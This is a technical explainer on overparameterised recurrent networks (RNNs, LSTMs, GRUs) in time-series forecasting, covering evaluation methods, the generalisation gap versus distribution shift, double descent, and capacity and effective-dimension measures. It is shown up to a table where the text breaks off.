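# Overparameterised recurrent networks in forecasting: why they can generalise, and why a good past fit does not guarantee a good forecast

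## Recurrent networks as forecasters, and two sources of error on new data

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as monthly sales or daily river flow, and a forecasting method uses the measurements so far to predict later ones. A recurrent neural network processes the series one step at a time and summarises the earlier steps in a fixed-length list of numbers called its state. Many of these networks are overparameterised, which means they have enough adjustable parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. This usually requires more parameters than observations. Some overparameterised networks forecast well, although classical statistics gives good reasons to expect them to forecast badly. Others fit the past closely, or even predict held-out parts of it, and then fail in actual use. These successes and failures have largely separate explanations.

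### From a series to a forecast

The simplest recurrent unit in common use dates from 1990 and bears the name of its inventor, Jeffrey Elman. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, write its update as

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $h_t$ is the state after that observation, and $\sigma$ is a function that squashes each entry into a fixed range. The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vector $b$ hold the parameters, which stay the same at every step, so a longer series does not need a larger network. An output layer, usually a weighted sum plus a constant, converts the state into a forecast. Predicting twelve months at once takes twelve such sums.

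The state dimension is the number of values the network carries from one step to the next. Apart from the current input, these values are the network's only information about the past. Jiao, Wang and Yan (2024), in *Approximation Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Regression*, prove that a somewhat larger feedforward network, which has no feedback loop, can reproduce a recurrent network's output at any given step. Recurrence therefore lets a network reuse one set of weights across time without giving it an exotic class of functions.

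Plain recurrent units are hard to train on long sequences. The training signal passes backwards through every step, and over many steps it tends to shrink towards zero or blow up. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem by adding a second component to the state, the cell state $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t.$$

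The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old content survives, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $g_t$ enters. Both gates contain numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous $h$. An output gate sets how much of the cell state reaches $h_t$. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, use LSTMs to predict river flow, which needs this kind of long memory because snow builds up over a winter and melts in spring.

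The gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014, is a simpler variant of the LSTM. It has two gates and no separate cell state, and each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate. In their survey of the forecasting literature, Hewamalage and colleagues report a comparison on electricity-load data in which LSTMs and GRUs performed about equally well and the older Elman unit did slightly worse.

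To train any of these networks, a forecaster cuts the series into overlapping windows, each containing a run of inputs followed by the value or values to predict. Kratzert and colleagues, for example, used 270 days of weather to predict one day's flow. Short series yield few windows. The longest monthly series that Hewamalage and colleagues took from the M3 competition, a large forecasting contest held in 2000, has 126 observations. With an 18-month horizon, a 15-month input window and the last 18 months held back, their formula gives 75 training windows. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their observations, so the 75 windows hold much less information than 75 independent examples would.

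Training starts from random weights. The software runs the windows through the network, measures the average error, and computes the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the error fastest. For a recurrent network, this calculation is called backpropagation through time because it traces each error back through all the earlier state updates. The software then moves every weight a small step against the gradient and repeats the process, often for hundreds of passes over the data. This procedure, called gradient descent, is designed only to lower the error on the windows supplied and includes no explicit requirement that the model be small or simple.

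### Counting the parameters

Take an LSTM with one input and 64 hidden units. Each unit needs 64 weights for the previous $h$, one weight for the input and one constant, and the network needs a full set of these for each of the three gates and for the candidate:

$$4 \times (64 \times 65 + 64) = 16{,}896.$$

An output layer that produces one number adds 65 parameters (64 weights and a constant), bringing the total to 16,961. A GRU of the same width has 12,672 parameters before its output layer. Both networks are tiny by current machine learning standards.

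Ten years of monthly data contain 120 observations, so the LSTM has about 141 parameters for each one. The classical expectation is that such a model memorises noise. A linear regression with as many independent coefficients as observations, for example, fits every data point exactly, including its noise. That noise will not recur, so the coefficients that reproduced it will distort later predictions. The LSTM looks like an extreme case of the same problem.

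Some forecasting evidence fits this expectation. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) trained a separate LSTM, with only six hidden units, on each of 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. They compared it with ETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing that has a handful of parameters. The LSTM fitted the training data more closely, with a normalised squared error of 1.84, against about 2.3 for ETS. But ETS was more accurate on one-step forecasts of the 18 months held back, with an average percentage error of 7.12%, against 11.67% for the LSTM.

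It is less clear how much of this is due to the parameter count. Makridakis and colleagues used one architecture for all the series, to save computing time, and trained it for 500 passes. In the same study, nearest-neighbour regression fitted the past much worse than the LSTM but forecast almost as badly, so a close fit to the past cannot be the only cause of poor forecasts. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) also note in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that the number of parameters is a poor measure of the complexity of machine-learning models, which is one reason forecasters seldom apply the classical penalties for model size to them. In some settings, error on new data falls again as a model grows past the size at which it can fit the training data exactly, a pattern called double descent.

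People also still train one network on one short series. *An Open-Source and Reproducible Implementation of LSTM and GRU Networks* (2025) describes software that does this, so the unfavourable ratio occurs in practice as well as in textbook examples.

### What the reported errors measure

In-sample error is the average error on the data used to fit the model. Gradient descent directly reduces this error and can often bring it close to zero if the network is large enough, so a forecaster can learn little from it alone.

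Out-of-sample error is the average error on data not used to fit the model. Validation error is out-of-sample error measured on data that a forecaster uses to make choices, such as how many hidden units to use or when to stop training. The validation data are not used to compute gradients, but they do affect which model is chosen, so after many such choices the chosen model's validation error tends to underestimate its error on new data. A final test set that is not used until all the choices have been made avoids this bias.

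The order of the data also matters in time series. Splitting days at random into training and test sets would let the model train on days that come after the ones it has to predict. It would also break the sequence that a recurrent network's state has to run through. The usual remedy is rolling-origin evaluation. The forecaster picks a forecast origin, the last observation the model may use, and predicts a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon. The forecaster then moves the origin forward and repeats the process. The training data may grow with each move (an expanding window) or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest values. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses an expanding window and notes that most practitioners prefer it, especially for short series.

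*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) applies the procedure to a 359-day test period and uses the 180 days before it only for tuning and for deciding when to stop training. A new origin every seven days gives 48 origins. At each one, every method forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses, which makes 54,720 forecasts per method. This is a far better test than a single origin, which might fall just before a holiday. But it is a smaller test than the total suggests, because the 30-day windows overlap, only about twelve would fit in the period without overlapping, and all of them fall within a single year.

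What such results show also depends on whether the network was retrained between forecast origins. The forecaster can retrain the weights at each origin, or keep them fixed and only update the network's state with the new observations. Hewamalage and colleagues say in their tutorial on evaluation that keeping them fixed is more common for machine-learning models, with only occasional retraining. A good score obtained with monthly retraining is weak evidence about how a network will perform if its weights stay fixed for two years.

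### The error identity

Fix a trained network, an error measure and a horizon. Call the process that generated the training data the old process, and the one that will generate the data to be forecast the future process. Then

*future error = in-sample error + (expected error on new data from the old process − in-sample error) + (expected error under the future process − expected error under the old process).*

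"Future error" here means expected error, so one lucky or unlucky month does not affect it. The identity holds because the intermediate terms cancel, and it requires no assumptions about networks or the world. It is useful because it separates two sources of error that the phrase "the model failed to generalise" does not distinguish.

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which is large when a network has fitted chance features of its sample. Theories of overparameterisation are attempts to explain why this gap can stay small when parameters far outnumber observations. The second bracket is the change in error caused by change in the process. It can be negative, for instance if the future is less noisy than the past.

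The training data alone cannot bound the second bracket. Suppose a shop's sales follow one pattern for 120 months. The pattern might then continue, or a competitor might open next door in month 121. The training series and the trained network are the same in both cases, but the second bracket is zero in the first and could be very large in the second. Any bound calculated from the 120 observations would also be the same in both cases, so it cannot be both informative and always correct. This is true for a network of any size, and equally for a two-parameter trend line.

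Formal results also separate these two sources of error. In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) prove a bound for processes that may change over time. With high probability, the expected error at the next step is at most the sum of a weighted average of the training errors, a term for the richness of the model family, and a term they call the discrepancy. The discrepancy is the largest gap, over all models in the family, between a model's expected error at the next step and the weighted average of its expected errors in the past. They state that nobody can estimate it without further assumptions, because the next observation has not happened yet.

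They then assume that the process changes slowly, so that the last $s$ observations can stand in for the future. This leaves an unmeasured remainder of up to $(s+1)/2 \times M\gamma$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\gamma$ the largest change in the process from one step to the next. If the process can shift by at most 1% a month and the last twelve months serve as the proxy, the remainder can reach 6.5% of the maximum loss. That is tolerable, but it relies on assuming that the 1% limit also holds for a month nobody has observed.

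Domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another, adds a further term. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that a model can fail in the new setting even if the inputs look like those in the old one. If no single model does well in both settings, a model that does well on the old data will not do well on the new.

Guarantees specific to recurrent networks usually assume that the second bracket is zero. Jiao and colleagues assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date, and that the influence of the past fades quickly. They then show that a recurrent network's error approaches the best achievable as observations accumulate, at a rate no other method could beat by much. The rate slows as the input window lengthens. For a moderately smooth relationship (smoothness index 2) and a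 twelve-month window, halving the excess squared error takes about sixteen times as much data. Their theorem also limits the network's width and depth so that its parameter count grows more slowly than the number of observations. It therefore does not cover a network with 16,961 parameters fitted to 120 months of data, even if the process never changes.

### Three tasks that share a name

People use "generalisation" for at least three forecasting tasks. The easiest is to predict new windows from the same process at the horizon used in training. Kratzert and colleagues trained a network on data from 531 river basins from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on the same basins from 1989 to 1999. Testing on earlier years is a fair check for overfitting if the rivers behaved alike in both decades, but it is a weaker check of how well the network would forecast in a later climate.

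A network trained to forecast one step ahead can reach month 18 by taking its own forecasts as inputs, but its early errors then feed into the later ones. Even if the process has not changed, a low one-step error therefore does not guarantee a low error at that range, and the identity has to be applied again with error measured at the longer horizon. Error that rises with the horizon does not by itself mean the model is bad. In the comparison by Makridakis and colleagues, a feedforward network that reused its own forecasts had an average percentage error of 9.53% over the first six months and 15.00% over months 13 to 18. The error of Theta, a simple statistical method, rose from 8.96% to 13.19% over the same periods, so most of the network's increase arose because the distant future is harder to predict by any method.

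The remaining task is to forecast after the process has changed, for example through posterior drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Rolling-origin evaluation detects only changes that fall within the record, since some of its origins will precede them. If a break comes later, Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even this procedure "would grossly underestimate the generalisation error".

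The forecaster's task depends partly on how the data enter the model. A series that wanders upward without limit will eventually leave the range of its training values, and Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models failing on such a series when given the raw levels. If the month-to-month changes keep the same distribution throughout, a network trained on those changes receives only new windows from the same process. Training on changes does not help the shop with the new competitor, because there the changes themselves follow a new pattern.

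## Why error can fall again when parameters outnumber observations

We assume for now that the process never changes, so the generalisation gap is the only risk on new data. In linear regression, this gap can shrink again as the model gains parameters, although classical statistics suggests it should keep widening. The reason is easier to see here than in a recurrent network because the error of linear regression has an exact formula.

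### One exact fit, then many

A linear regression uses $n$ observations of an outcome $y$, each with $p$ features. In forecasting, the features might be the last $p$ months of sales. Each outcome is a weighted sum of its features plus noise, $y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon$, and the regression estimates the $p$ weights in $\beta$. The ratio $c = p/n$ is the number of parameters per observation.

When $c$ is below 1, no choice of weights fits every outcome, so least squares gives the weights with the smallest total squared error. At $c = 1$ there are as many unknowns as equations, so generally exactly one set of weights reproduces the training data. This is the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Because there is only one exact fit, its weights must reproduce the noise, however large that makes them.

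A single observation shows how bad this can get. With one feature, the exact fit is $\hat\beta = y/x = \beta + \varepsilon/x$. If $x$ happens to be 0.1, noise of size 1 throws the weight off by 10, a squared error of 100. Now give the same observation 100 features. Infinitely many sets of weights fit it exactly, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. Here it is

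$$\hat\beta = \frac{x\,y}{\lVert x\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{to which the noise contributes} \qquad \frac{x\,\varepsilon}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

If each feature has variance 1, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is around 100, so noise of size 1 adds only about 0.01 to the squared error of the weights. The noise is still in the fit, but it is spread over 100 weights and has little effect on the prediction for a new observation with a different mix of features.

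The estimate loses signal because its weights can only point along $x$, so they capture only the part of $\beta$ in that direction. On average, that part accounts for one hundredth of $\beta$'s squared length. With $n$ observations and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the minimum-norm solution captures on average $n/p$ of the squared length.

With many observations, the high error near the threshold comes from combinations of features that hardly vary in the training sample. The fit has to put a very large weight on such a combination to reproduce the noise that happens to correlate with it. In large random samples, the variation along the weakest combination the fit uses is proportional to $|1-\sqrt{c}|$, which is about 0.05 at $c = 1.1$ and 1 at $c = 4$. The same noise therefore distorts the weight on that combination about twenty times as much at $c = 1.1$ as at $c = 4$.

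Training can reach the minimum-norm solution without an explicit constraint on the norm. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent on the squared error of a linear regression converges to this solution if the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough.

### The error formula, with numbers

Hastie and colleagues also derive the error for large samples. They assume independent observations, and in the simplest case the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let $s^2$ be the noise variance and $b^2$ the squared signal, which is the sum of the squared true weights. The excess error, meaning the expected squared error on new data beyond the unavoidable $s^2$, is

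$$
\text{excess error} =
\begin{cases}
s^2\,\dfrac{c}{1-c} & \text{if } c<1,\\[2ex]
\dfrac{s^2}{c-1} + \left(1-\dfrac1c\right) b^2 & \text{if } c>1.
\end{cases}
$$

The terms in $s^2$ are the damage done by fitted noise. The term in $b^2$ is the signal that the minimum-norm solution misses. With $s^2 = 1$ and $b^2 = 4$:

| $c$ | Parameters if $n = 120$ | Fitted noise | Missed signal | Excess error |
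|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 108 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 132 | 10.00 | 0.36 | 10.36 |
| 4 | 480 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

In-sample error is zero in the last three rows, so it does not show that the 132-parameter model has three times the out-of-sample error of the 480-parameter model.

These large-sample figures are already accurate at 120 observations. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) gives a version for finite samples with normally distributed features, in which the expected error is 1.02 with 60 parameters and 3.33 with 480. The expected error is infinite when $p$ is within one of $n$.

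In this example the second descent does not produce a good model. Past the threshold, the error is lowest at $c = 2$, where it is 3.00, and any model with $c$ below 0.75 has a lower error. As the models grow further, their error rises back towards 4, the excess error from ignoring the features and always predicting zero. Very large models of this kind avoid very large errors mainly because their weights shrink, which brings their predictions close to zero. The squared length of $\hat\beta$ is about 13.6 at $c = 1.1$, 1.3 at $c = 4$ and 0.5 at $c = 10$, compared with a true value of 4.

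The formula also implies that more data can make the error larger. If a model has 120 parameters, increasing the number of observations from 60 to 109 lowers $c$ from 2 to 1.1 and raises the error from 3 to about 10.

### When the large model wins

The table somewhat understates how well large models do compared with small ones, because every row assumes that the regression includes all the features that matter. In practice, a small model leaves some of them out.

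Hastie and colleagues also analyse models that omit relevant features. An omitted feature that is unrelated to the included ones acts as extra noise, and the fit amplifies it just as it amplifies ordinary noise. Adding the feature turns some of that noise into signal. Suppose the total squared signal is still 4 and the model lacks a share $1/(1+c)$ of it, so that each added feature helps a little less than the one before. Then no model below the threshold beats predicting zero. Past the threshold, the error falls to about 3.74 near $c = 6$, slightly below the error of 4 from predicting zero.

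Unequal feature variances can help much more. Suppose a few hidden variables drive the outcome, and each feature is a noisy reading of those variables. For example, a retailer's sales might depend on local income and the weather, with hundreds of recorded indicators reflecting one or the other. The features then vary strongly along a few shared directions and weakly along many others. Small weights can capture the signal in the strong directions, while the fitted noise spreads over the weak ones, where it hardly affects a forecast. Each additional feature also helps average out the errors in the readings. In one example with 20 hidden variables, the error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest for the largest models. Later work on benign overfitting, where an exact fit to noisy data forecasts almost as well as possible, gives the precise condition on the weak directions.

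Forecasting inputs often resemble this second case. The last 24 months of a sales series share a trend and a seasonal pattern, so they vary together along a few directions. A large model gains more from this if those directions also predict next month's sales.

### From perceptrons to deep networks

The peak is older than deep learning. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, trace observations of it in linear regression and in perceptrons, simple one-layer classifiers, back to at least the 1980s. The physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues described it for perceptrons around 1990. It attracted little attention until 2019, when Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the whole curve double descent. They found it in random forests and small neural networks as well as in regression on random features. In one of their experiments,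 which Lafon and Thomas reproduce, they trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and the peak came at about 10,000 features.

In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks, including image classifiers trained on data in which 15% of the labels were deliberately wrong. They also changed the horizontal axis to effective model complexity, which is the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number, so a network of fixed size can pass through the threshold during training. Its test error then falls, rises and falls again over successive epochs (passes over the training data).

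### Tests on time series

The theory assumes independent observations, but overlapping windows of a series are far from independent. Ribeiro, Hendriks and colleagues therefore tested for double descent directly in *Beyond Occam's Razor in System Identification* (2020). They simulated a system whose output depends on its own last two values and on the last two values of an outside input. Their model predicted the next output from random nonlinear transformations of those four numbers. They trained it on 400 time steps and varied the number of weights from 40 to 400,000.

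One-step test error peaked at about 400 weights and then fell again, as in the formula. Error also fell a second time when the model used its own earlier predictions as inputs, which matters for forecasts many steps ahead. The sum of squared weights peaked at the threshold and declined after it. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same pattern in one-step predictions of the speed of a real pulley driven by two electric motors. This is good evidence that double descent can still occur when data depend on earlier values. But these models take a fixed window of past values and carry no learned state, so they are not recurrent networks.

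The main evidence on deep forecasting networks concerns training time. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues, 2023) tested three published forecasters, FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer, on nine public datasets. All three are Transformers, which process a whole window at once instead of carrying a state from step to step. The datasets cover electricity use, exchange rates, road traffic, weather, influenza-like illness and four records from power-grid equipment. Earlier work had trained these models for at most ten epochs and stopped once the validation error had failed to improve for three. Assandri and colleagues allowed 1,000 epochs, stopped lowering the learning rate (the size of each gradient step) after epoch 5, and left the other settings unchanged.

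Some of the validation curves have the double-descent shape. On the exchange-rate data, Autoformer's validation loss rose from below 1 to more than 2 by about epoch 100, then fell below its earlier minimum. Longer training had a mixed effect on test error. FEDformer improved on about 62.5% of the benchmarks, and the average gain was 6%. Across the 36 combinations of dataset and horizon in the paper's table of squared errors, longer training reduced FEDformer's error in 23, Autoformer's in 19 and Informer's in 17. It roughly doubled Autoformer's error on exchange rates at a horizon of 336 steps, from 0.509 to 1.08.

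A gain from longer training is also weak evidence of a second descent. A model whose training stopped after ten epochs may have been undertrained, in which case its error would have kept falling without any peak. Assandri and colleagues kept the size of each network fixed, so they did not test whether a larger Transformer forecasts better than one near the threshold.

Comparable tests on recurrent networks are rare. The closest either leave the recurrent weights untrained or train an LSTM on a task other than forecasting.

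Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, study echo state networks, which are recurrent networks whose input and recurrent weights stay fixed at random values while only the output layer is trained. Their theory covers a linear version trained on many independent sequences. Test error did not peak as the state dimension grew past the number of training sequences, whereas it peaked clearly when the network was replaced by ordinary random projections of the inputs.

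The difference comes from these networks' fading memory, which means that an input's influence shrinks by a constant factor with every step. If it halves each time, an input from twenty steps back counts for about a millionth as much as the latest one. Extra state values then mostly repeat information about the recent past. The number of directions the output layer can effectively use therefore stays well below the number of training sequences, and the network never reaches the threshold, however many values its state holds.

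This argument depends on the faint old inputs being negligible, which a small penalty on the weights or the computer's rounding can ensure. The exception in *A Random Matrix Perspective of Echo State Networks* (Moahker, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, is a network with no fading and almost no penalty. The paper leaves LSTMs and other fully trained recurrent networks to future work. An LSTM's gates can learn to hold information for a long time, so it is unclear how far the result applies to LSTMs.

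Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, trained a full LSTM with 60 hidden units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it for 1,000 epochs without regularisation. Between epochs 500 and 1,000, its test loss went through about eight cycles of slow increase followed by an abrupt drop. The drops coincided with changes in the network's dynamics between a stable regime and a chaotic one, in which tiny differences in the state grow over time. The lowest test loss came at epoch 114, before any of these cycles. No such cycles appeared in ten repetitions with a small network and a low learning rate. The repeated drops may well be a different phenomenon from double descent, but Wei and colleagues leave this open.

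Nobody appears to have published a forecasting experiment that trains LSTMs or GRUs of many sizes on the same series and plots out-of-sample error on both sides of the threshold.

### Does the peak matter in practice?

Many researchers think that double descent has received more attention than it deserves. The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that it rarely appears in real applications. Practitioners normally regularise their models, at least by stopping training early, and the peak in error is then not expected. Double descent is also generally absent from the large studies of how error changes with the size of language and vision models.

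The regression example supports the view that double descent results from a lack of regularisation. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the training loss, which shrinks the fitted parameters. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best penalty strength can be calculated exactly. With $s^2 = 1$ and $b^2 = 4$ as before, the best penalty cuts the excess error from 9.00 to 1.40 at $c = 0.9$ and from 10.36 to 1.71 at $c = 1.1$, but only from 3.33 to 3.24 at $c = 4$. With the best penalty at each $c$, the error only rises as $c$ grows, so both the peak and the second descent disappear.

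Experiments also show that regularisation reduces the peak in error. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the peak weakened as they raised the ridge penalty. Klishin and colleagues reconstructed maps of sea-surface temperature from a limited number of sensors, using 100 spatial patterns. When noise or unmodelled patterns were present and they used no regularisation, the error spiked, usually when the number of sensors was close to 100. A ridge-type penalty removed the spike in every configuration they tried.

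Models with more parameters than observations can still forecast best after a tuned penalty removes the peak. In the regression with omitted features, the best unpenalised model had an error of 3.74 near $c = 6$. With a tuned penalty, the lowest error is about 3.35, near $c = 1.4$. This model still has more parameters than observations, but its size is close to the one that was worst without a penalty. When hidden variables underlie the features, Hastie and colleagues find that the best penalty for very large models approaches zero, so the minimum-norm solution needs no added penalty in that case.

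People also end up at the threshold in practice. Klishin and colleagues note that engineers who build simplified simulations commonly use exactly as many measurement points as patterns, which is the worst choice without regularisation. The spike in error appeared in the documentation of a popular software package, but no one discussed it as a distinct phenomenon. A forecaster who fits an unpenalised regression with 100 lagged inputs to 120 months of data runs the same risk.

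Early stopping is harder to judge. The LSTM that Wei and colleagues trained supports it, since the error never again fell as low as it did at epoch 114. The Transformer results suggest that stopping after three epochs without improvement can be too soon. A forecaster can account for both findings by training long enough to find the epoch with the lowest validation error and keeping the model from that epoch. However, a hundred times as much training is a lot for an average gain of 6% on the benchmarks that improve.

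Another objection is that double descent may result from plotting error against raw parameter count, which may be the wrong measure of model size. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) instead uses an effective number of parameters, which depends on how strongly a model's predictions for unseen inputs rely on individual training outcomes. For decision trees, boosting and regression on random features, this change turns the double descent curve back into the familiar U shape. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies the same idea to neural networks that tell cats from dogs, and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for new examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also argues that effective dimension can explain double descent, and that the effect is not unique to deep learning.

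In the regression example with 120 observations, the effective count on new inputs is 1,200 for the 132-parameter fit and 40 for the 480-parameter fit, so by this measure the larger model is simpler. But the effective count accounts only for the noise a model fits, not the signal it misses. An ordinary regression with 30 parameters also has an effective count of 40, yet its excess error is 0.33, compared with 3.33 for the 480-parameter fit, because it misses none of the signal.

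This objection explains the curve, but a forecaster choosing a model still faces it, because they set the number of hidden units and the length of training and learn the effective number of parameters only after fitting. A linear regression with as many parameters per observation as the 64-unit LSTM on ten years of monthly data would be far past the threshold. For the LSTM, the threshold also depends on how long and how hard the forecaster trains it, so the same network could be short of the threshold after ten epochs and past it after a thousand.

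## Capacity and effective dimension

The 64-unit LSTM has 16,961 parameters whether it is trained for ten epochs or a thousand, so its parameter count does not reflect the effect of training. The count also does not distinguish capacity from effective dimension. Capacity is what a class of models could fit over all possible settings of the weights. Effective dimension measures how much of that freedom is used, as the number of parameter directions that the data determine, given the penalty or prior. A network can have a very large capacity and a small effective dimension.

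### What a recurrent network could fit

The classic measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It applies to models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales will rise next month. It is the largest number $d$ of inputs for which a class of models can produce all $2^d$ possible sets of answers. A straight line can split three points in a plane in all eight ways, but it cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the parameter count. For example, the rule "yes when $\sin(ax)$ is positive" has one parameter, $a$, and an infinite VC dimension.

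With high probability, the expected error of every model in a class exceeds its in-sample error by at most a constant times $\sqrt{d \log n / n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class and $n$ is the number of independent observations. If a network can fit every possible set of labels for 120 training windows, then $d$ is at least 120, and with $n = 120$ the square root is at least about 2.2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Even with $d = 5$ and the same $n$, the square root is 0.45.

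In the 1990s Dasgupta and Sontag, and then Koiran and Sontag, bounded the VC dimension of recurrent networks. *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes these bounds as polynomial in the size of the network. *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* (2019) points out that they cover only linear or threshold networks, or networks with a single input. A forecaster who feeds in one series at a time meets the single-input condition, but a bound that grows with the number of weights is no use when there are far more weights than training windows.

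Longer sequences raise capacity too. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* (2023) proves that, for sigmoid networks, the number of training sequences needed can grow in proportion to the number of weights times the sequence length. With a little random noise added to every neuron's output, the dependence on length becomes logarithmic. A noiseless state can store a long history in the far decimal places of its values, but slight noise erases those digits.

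Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, because it takes the actual training inputs into account and also covers numerical forecasts. It is

$$\mathfrak{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{h}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i\,h(x_i)\right],$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs, the $\epsilon_i$ are coin flips worth $+1$ or $-1$, and $h$ ranges over the models in the class. For each set of flips, the supremum picks out the model whose outputs match the flips best. A single fixed model has complexity 0, since its matches average out. A class with outputs between $-1$ and $1$ that can match every set of flips has complexity 1.

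### Weight sizes instead of weight counts

Rademacher complexity can be small for a model with any number of parameters, provided the weights are small. Take linear forecasts $w^\top x$ whose weights have length at most $B$, on inputs of length at most $A$. For given coin flips, the best $w$ points along $\sum_i \epsilon_i x_i$ and gives $(B/n)\,\lVert\sum_i \epsilon_i x_i\rVert$. The flips largely cancel, so on average this sum has length at most $A\sqrt n$, and the complexity is at most $AB/\sqrt n$. With $A = B = 1$ and 120 observations, the bound is about 0.09, whether there are ten features or ten thousand. Extra features can still raise the bound, because they usually make the inputs longer, which increases $A$.

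Capacity is harder to bound for recurrent networks because they apply the same matrix at every step. Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024), in *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a generalisation bound that depends on the network's width and the sizes of its weight matrices. They assume that the training sequences are independent draws from one distribution, that the inputs, weights and loss are bounded, and that the loss changes at a limited rate. Their theorem covers classification by plain recurrent units, and they leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

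The bound depends on the sequence length $t$ through the sum $1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{t-1}$, where $r$ is the largest factor by which the recurrent matrix can stretch the state. For $r = 0.9$, the sum is 7.2 after 12 steps and 10 after 120. For $r = 1.1$, it is 21 after 12 steps and about 927,000 after 120. A squashing function such as tanh keeps the state in a fixed range, so the bound grows far more slowly. Keeping $r$ below 1 also controls the bound, but it shortens the network's memory. At $r = 0.9$, an input from 120 steps back retains at most about three millionths of its weight.

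Other work avoids the exponential growth by restricting the network or the training. *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures* (2024) gives bounds that do not grow with sequence length for stable state-space models, which are closely related to recurrent networks. *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* gives a guarantee for heavily overparameterised networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the data. The amount of data needed for this guarantee grows only polynomially, or nearly so, with sequence length.

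These bounds are still far above measured error. Cheng and colleagues computed their complexity term for networks with 32 to 128 hidden units, trained on between 23,000 and 93,000 word sequences, and got values from 8.4 to 22.9, leaving out constant factors. The guarantee adds twice this term to the in-sample error, so even the smallest value adds about 17 times the largest possible loss, which is 1. The bound is on average 14% tighter than the next best one for tanh networks, but this makes little difference when it is so far above the maximum loss.

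A short series would make the bound too loose to be useful even if the complexity term were zero. The bound includes a term for chance variation in the sample, $3C\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $C$ is the largest possible loss, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $n$ is the number of independent examples. The longest monthly M3 series gave 75 training windows. Even if these were independent, the term would be $0.47C$ at 95% confidence, and they are not independent because they overlap.

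In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, although the same networks predict well when trained on the true labels. The class of networks has the same VC dimension in both cases, and the same Rademacher complexity on the same images, so neither measure of capacity can explain why one trained network generalises and the other does not. Weight sizes might explain it, if fitting random labels takes larger weights, but that explanation would depend on the particular solution that training reached.

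### How many directions the data determine

Suppose we nudge the weights of a trained network slightly. In some directions the training loss rises steeply, so the data have pinned the weights down there. In others it hardly moves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, records this curvature. For a network with $k$ parameters it has $k$ eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$, each of which is the curvature along one of $k$ perpendicular directions. The effective dimension is

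$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}.$$

The constant $z > 0$ sets how much curvature is enough to count. A direction with $\lambda_i$ far above $z$ adds almost 1, one with $\lambda_i = z$ adds a half, and one with $\lambda_i$ far below $z$ adds almost nothing. Here is a model with 1,000 parameters, at $z = 1$:

| Eigenvalue | Number of directions | Each adds | Together |
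|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
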